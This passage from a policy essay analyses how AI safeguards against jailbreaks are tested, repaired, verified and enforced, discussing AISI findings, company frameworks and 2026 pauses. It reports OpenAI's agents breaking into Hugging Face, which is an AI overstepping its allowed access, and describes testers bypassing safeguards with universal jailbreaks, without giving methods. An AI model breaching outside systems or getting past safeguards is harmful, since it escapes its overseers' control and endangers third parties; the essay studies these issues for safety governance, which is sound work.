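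The failure rate *f* isn't constant either. A jailbreak can help other attackers find new ones, and more people want to break a model as it becomes more useful. If there are few failures in the first few months, a developer that estimates *f* from that period could badly underestimate it.

The average also doesn't show how long each break lasts. Ten breaks of three days and one of 30 days give the same average unavailability. Someone who needs regular advice for weeks would get much less from the short breaks, but a gang whose AI agent can finish an attack in two days could use any of them. Attackers also keep any answers they got before the safeguard was repaired.

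### What repeated tests have found

In late 2025, AISI reported a rise in the expert effort needed to bypass safeguards, based on two leading systems released six months apart. Its testers bypassed the first system's biological safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, but needed more than seven hours and a new universal jailbreak to bypass the second's.

The roughly 40-fold increase is good evidence that developers can build stronger safeguards, but it doesn't show whether safeguards weaken after deployment, because it compares two systems instead of following one over time. AISI also made the comparison for biological misuse, one of the best-defended areas, and often found jailbreaks for other harmful requests much more easily. Some recent systems were still vulnerable to basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, and AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it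 had tested.

In 2026, AISI, an external tester, still needed only six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request in the test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

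Anthropic has given unusually precise dates for Fable 5, which it released on June 9, 2026. By June 12, the US government knew of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed the model's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government imposed export controls that day, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality. On June 30, Anthropic announced a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

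Outsiders found the weakness within three days of launch, and Anthropic had a repair within another 18 days. If the model had stayed available and such breaks occurred every ten months, 18-day repairs alone would have left the safeguard unavailable 6% of the time.

Anthropic would not count this bypass as serious because several weaker models could find the same flaws and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. This is a fair argument about severity, but it comes from the company whose safeguards failed. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique. The new classifier also flags more harmless coding requests, so a developer with a limit on false refusals would have to retest its false refusal rate too.

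More regular data could come from programmes that continue after launch. Anthropic announced a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and a team to watch the main reporting channels day and night. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* describes over 700,000 GPU-hours of automated search for universal jailbreaks, with further automated red teaming throughout deployment. OpenAI promises to reproduce, mitigate and retest reported jailbreaks. If the companies published how many jailbreaks were found each month and how long each fix took, outsiders could start to estimate the terms in the formula. The best-known bounty results, such as the contest in which four people beat Anthropic's older classifiers, come from single events and can't show a trend.

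### What a verification scheme needs

To keep a KCI valid, a developer needs a test interval, a list of events that trigger an extra test, external risk indicators, an independent tester, a response deadline and a log. Campos and colleagues ask for most of these in some form. The grades that Stelling and colleagues gave in December 2025 show that the companies had promised little of this.

| Element | SaferAI framework | Frameworks of twelve companies |
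|---|---|---|
| Test interval | Fixed intervals for capability tests; "continuous" monitoring of safeguards | Seven score 10% or less on the frequency of capability tests; none scores above 43% on monitoring safeguards |
| Triggers | Growth in training computation; better prompts and tools | Seven score 10% or less on allowing for later improvements to a model |
| External risk indicators | Developers should identify and monitor them | Ten score 10% or less |
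| Independent tester | Outsiders vet the methods and run their own tests | Ten score 10% or less on outside repetition of safeguard tests |
| Response deadline | A process for rapid decisions, with no deadline | NVIDIA scores 75% on escalation; at least five score 10% or less |
| Log | A continuously updated risk register | OpenAI and NVIDIA score highest on risk tracking, with 75% |

The SaferAI framework is more specific about testing capabilities than about testing safeguards, as was the version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues graded. They gave it full marks for stating how often Anthropic would test a model's capabilities, but it committed Anthropic to reviewing the performance of safeguards only "on a reasonable cadence".

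A full safeguard test every six days would be impractical. At the wages assumed earlier, the 59 clean campaigns needed to support a 95% target cost $472,000, so running them every six days would cost about $29 million a year. Each 80-hour campaign would also take a tester two working weeks. But a developer can look for a break without measuring the whole leak again. It could replay known attacks every day, run an automated search continuously, and have a few people start new campaigns each week. If a break had raised the leak from 5% to 50%, five campaigns would have a 97% chance of at least one success. That chance would still be 23% if the leak had stayed at 5%, so one success should lead to a larger test before anyone concludes that the safeguards have got worse.

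Safeguards can lose effectiveness between scheduled tests, so the developer should also retest after it changes the model, the monitor or the available settings, and after someone publishes a new jailbreak or a much better scaffold. Changes in external indicators should trigger a new risk estimate, but few companies commit to monitoring these indicators. Google DeepMind scored highest for considering information from outside its model tests, including its own progress in speeding up AI research. Meta acknowledged that cost may become less of a barrier to misuse.

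Independent testers must be able to test the version that customers use, including after repairs, which AISI could not do for GPT-5.5. They must also be free to report what they find, but none of the twelve companies had promised not to interfere with outside findings.

Clymer and colleagues set the response deadline at one month, but they call this an arbitrary stand-in for the time a developer expects to need. It suits their simulation, where a jailbreak takes three months to push risk over the limit. But if safeguards suffered a serious break every ten months and each repair took a month, they would be unavailable 10% of the time. Clymer and colleagues recommend practising the response before launch, and NVIDIA has promised regular safety drills. Staff could try to find and fix a jailbreak that colleagues had planted in a test copy, so that the developer could measure how long a repair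 takes.

A deadline can depend on the jailbreak's severity. Anthropic is drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score jailbreaks by how far they take the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work they take to use, and how easily others can find them. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures immediately after confirming the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, so the response would start after the harm had begun. Developers should also rescore jailbreaks over time, since one that only a specialist can find today may be on a public forum next week.

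The log should record when each break became available to attackers, when the developer learned of it, when the repair took effect, and which version of the system it affected. A single developer's log would give only a rough failure rate. One break in ten months is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true average rate anywhere from one break in about 33 years to one in less than two months. At the highest rate in that range, monthly tests would leave the safeguards down about 23% of the time instead of 5%. Developers could narrow the range by pooling their logs if they agreed on what counts as a serious break.

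### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses nearly all of these options. Users can train away the model's refusals, as thieves could with stolen weights. AISI explains that users can also switch off the model's monitors. The developer can't patch copies it doesn't host. In the proof-test formula, the repair time is infinite, so one break disables the safeguards permanently, and it may come on the first day. The developer should therefore give refusal training and filters almost no credit against a determined attacker.

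The developer could instead try to keep the dangerous ability out of the weights. AISI reports early evidence that removing certain harmful data from training can prevent a model from learning harmful skills while preserving useful ones, although it is unclear how well this works in practice. A KCI for such a model might be the amount of further training an attacker would need to restore the missing ability. The developer could measure this before release and keep testing its own copy afterwards, but it couldn't withdraw the model if the result got worse.

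An open-weight model therefore needs a safety margin large enough to last as long as people might use it. Suppose better tools double the model's rate of harmful events each year. To stay within a 1% tolerance three years after release, the model would have to start at about 0.00126 harmful events a year, an eighth of the rate that would meet the tolerance on release day. A hosted model could start at the higher rate, because its developer could add safeguards as the tools improved.

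Clymer and colleagues also mention a possible argument that open-weight models may offset their danger by making society more resilient. A developer that relied on this argument would have to track society's defences, for instance by measuring how quickly companies fix newly discovered flaws.

Open-weight models also limit how long the safeguards on hosted models can keep an ability away from criminals. AISI cites outside estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months. It argues that strong safeguards on the leading models still give defenders time to prepare before an ability becomes cheap and widely available. If the lag were four months and a developer's safeguards failed after two, defenders would lose half of that time.

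## What happens when the required control level is not met

For every KRI-KCI pair, Campos and colleagues require a developer that cannot reach the KCI threshold to put development on hold until it can. Without this rule, a developer could miss the threshold, know that it was exceeding its risk tolerance, and release the model anyway.

### What a halt has to cover

Which activity the developer needs to stop depends on which safeguard is too weak. Weak filters matter mostly once the public can use the model, so withholding the release may be enough. Weak security matters as soon as the weights exist, and pausing training would still leave them exposed to theft, so the developer would have to move them somewhere safer or delete them. If someone publishes a jailbreak after launch, the developer may have to withdraw a model that customers already rely on, which is likely to be the most expensive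 halt. SaferAI's rule mentions only development, but Stelling and colleagues widen it to "development or deployment" in their account of what companies should promise.

The halt also has to come quickly. In the ransom case, the model would pose a risk of 4% a year without safeguards, and the tolerance is 1%. If the safeguards failed completely, each month would add about a third of a percentage point of risk, and the developer would use up the year's tolerance in three months. A promise to act "promptly", with no deadline, could easily allow a delay that long.

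### How SaferAI graded the promises to halt

In the 2025 grading of twelve companies, none scored above 50% for a policy of halting when safeguards fall short. Four companies scored 50%, and the other eight scored 25% or less. Even the four best promises had gaps:

| Company | What it promised | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | To "halt further development" at its Critical capability thresholds | Any promise to withdraw a released model |
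| Anthropic (version 2.2) | To pause training of more capable models, and to withdraw a released model as a last resort | Equally firm wording about deployment |
| Meta | To stop development if safeguards fail | Any duty to stop if other models already enable the same harm |
| xAI | That it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" | A firm commitment, since it need not act even if the risk is "material and unjustifiable" |

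xAI's grade looks generous, since companies that made firmer promises received the same mark.

Most of the twelve frameworks use discretionary wording about pausing, such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and executives usually make the final decision. OpenAI's leadership is responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks". In practice, this allows the leadership to raise the company's risk tolerance after learning that the safeguards missed their target.

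There is a reasonable case for giving executives some discretion, because a failed test can be a false alarm. In the earlier example of five weekly attack campaigns, safeguards that still met their 95% target would let at least one campaign through 23% of the time. A company that stopped all development each time would soon abandon either the test or the rule. Instead, it could automatically pause for a short time after a failed test and run a larger test during the pause. Executives would then have discretion only over how to respond to the second result.

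### Clauses about competitors

Several frameworks let a company relax its safeguards because of what a competitor has done. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer had released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent protection. It reasoned that its own model would then add little risk. If it lowered them, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation. OpenAI has a similar clause. In version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind added a clause that lets it weigh the extra risk from its model against the risk competitors already pose. Meta's threshold applies only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat.

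The reasoning is sound in the narrow case where criminals can already get the same help from another model, because one company's halt then protects hardly anyone. Stelling and colleagues report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also warns that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

Each company's standard then depends on everyone else's. Suppose an established company has safeguards that are 90% effective, and a newcomer releases an equally capable model with safeguards that are 80% effective. The established company can cite the newcomer and drop to 80% too, which doubles the share of risk that its safeguards let through. The next company to release a model will compare itself with two competitors at 80%. Standards can keep falling this way without any company breaking its policy.

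A competitor clause would be safer if the company had to show that the two models are interchangeable for an attacker. It would have to test the competitor's model for dangerous capabilities and resistance to jailbreaks, which it can do with any publicly available model. It could not easily test how well the competitor protects its weights, so the clause is a poor justification for weaker security.

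### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's original policy contained the best-known version of the halt rule. According to GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, removed that commitment.

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Suppose four companies each add a 1% yearly risk of some disaster. If one pauses, the total falls from about 4% to about 3%, and by less if criminals switch to the other three companies' models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but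 wanted to prepare for it.

In its announcement, Anthropic adds that its thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had also moved slowly. One company might be unable to provide some of the protection that future models would need, and Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that security level 5 is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

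These reasons differ in strength. The ambiguity made it hard to persuade other companies and governments, but the rule still worked inside Anthropic, which added the safeguards as a precaution while still unsure. Anthropic, which has since given up the rule, also says the old policy pushed it to develop better classifiers because it needed them to comply. This is some of the best evidence that the prospect of a halt can improve safeguards even if the halt never happens. The collective action argument is stronger, because SaferAI's rule has no exception for a company whose competitors do not halt.

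The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely saw its policy change as a broken promise, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Thezvi also asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. In Anthropic's defence, it changed the policy before the choice arose and explained its reasons at length, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. But outsiders can't rely much on a pledge that a company withdraws when it expects the pledge to become hard to keep.

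The remaining commitments to delay cover only "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined in version 3.0 as models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

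The case between these two is a close race in which at least one competitor is careless or secretive. This may well be the most likely situation, and Anthropic does not promise to delay in it. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but every company has that freedom.

The new policy makes it harder to use competitors as an excuse for going ahead. If a comparison with them plays a major part in the decision, Anthropic must publish its analysis of the competition, subject to redactions. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also explicitly approve the risk report. Other decisions need approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy.

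### What stopped work in 2026

OpenAI's pause of work on its Astra models came closest to SaferAI's rule. OpenAI's framework already defined a Critical level of hacking ability, which a model reaches if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. It paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI acted before it was certain, much as Karnofsky's buffer would require.

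Work resumed in stages. On August 18, OpenAI reported that some Astra training and testing met the requirements but that "a significant number of workloads" remained paused until staff moved them to more secure systems. Under SaferAI's rule, a halt should end this way, with each activity restarting when its safeguards are good enough.

However, OpenAI seems to have set the capability threshold before Astra but not the security required once a model crossed it. When Stelling and colleagues graded OpenAI's framework, the framework described the security needed for models at the High level in detail, but not the security needed at the Critical level. OpenAI set what it called the "new security bar" after the finding that Astra might have crossed the threshold. The bar appears to have been demanding, since much of OpenAI's own work failed to meet it, but another company in the same position could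 have chosen a bar that it already met.

The pause was also narrower than the promise to "halt further development" suggests, because work that met the bar continued. That may be better than a complete stop, since researchers need to run a model to test its safeguards. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work when deciding what to restart. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and therefore needed stronger safeguards during development and before release. SaferAI's rule would allow a release once those safeguards met their target, but a target that is only weeks old is weaker evidence than one set before anyone knew what the model could do.

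In another pause, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It then restored a more limited way to run code and assessed each activity before allowing it to resume. The break-in triggered this pause, not a missed KCI threshold, although a containment threshold might have stopped the same work earlier.

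OpenAI's training pause is harder to classify. *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that for two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on its latest models intended for deployment. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) links that month's changes to both the break-in and the finding about Astra. OpenAI was also rewriting its safety framework while it decided how to apply it.

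Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 in June because of restrictions the US government ordered after a reported weakness in the model's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company complied but disagreed that a "narrow potential jailbreak" justified recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop essentially all new releases by the leading developers.

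The government and the developer would both have benefited from agreeing on a threshold in advance. If the threshold had been "no known universal jailbreak", Fable 5 would have met it, because testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding one. If it had been "no bypass of any kind", the model would have failed, and according to Anthropic, so would every competing model. Without an agreed threshold, the government could treat the bypass as a reason for drastic action while the developer considered it minor.

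### Who could enforce a pair

A company's board can stop a release faster than any outsider, and it can see confidential test results. Campos and colleagues want the board to oversee the managers who make risk decisions, because they may give too much weight to short-term performance. Few companies promise this oversight. Of the twelve companies graded in 2025, nine scored 10% or less for a board committee that oversees risk. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver each scored 90%. OpenAI's board can reverse management's decisions, and at Naver the board or its risk committee makes the final decision.

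A board still depends on reports from the managers below it, and Campos and colleagues warn that managers at each level have an incentive to pass on good news. They propose an internal audit team that reports directly to a board committee. Seven companies, including OpenAI, scored zero for internal audit. OpenAI's powerful board committee may therefore have to rely on reports from the managers it is supposed to check.

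Outside auditors are more independent but slower. G42 scored 90% for promising annual external audits of its compliance with its framework. If a shortfall is equally likely to begin at any point in the year, an annual audit would find it about six months later on average. In the ransom case, six months of complete safeguard failure would create a risk of about 2%, twice the yearly tolerance. Auditors can only report a missed target, unless a law or contract attaches consequences to the report.

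Staff may notice sooner that a required control level has not been met. Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with employees who have regular clearance, lets them report violations anonymously, and updates the board on these reports every quarter. Internal reporting would work better with a numerical KCI, because an engineer can easily report that a filter blocks 93% of attacks when the policy requires 95%, while reporting that the chief executive has accepted a weak argument takes more confidence.

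Laws can add a penalty. California's SB 53, which also covers models a company uses only internally, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that earned $10 million a day from a model would lose more from a three-hour delay than from one such fine. The penalty would matter more if each day of non-compliance counted as a separate violation, but it is still unclear whether it does.

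A law of this kind also can't enforce a promise a company has not made. If a framework says the company "may" pause, the company complies whether it pauses or not. The European Union partly avoids this problem. Developers can show they comply with its AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give regulators a framework that meets specified criteria. A regulator could go further by setting the KCI threshold itself and ordering a halt when a developer misses it. Such an order would apply to competitors too, which would answer Anthropic's main objection to pausing alone. Anthropic supports giving the government the power to block unsafe releases, as long as the government follows a transparent legal process based on technical facts.
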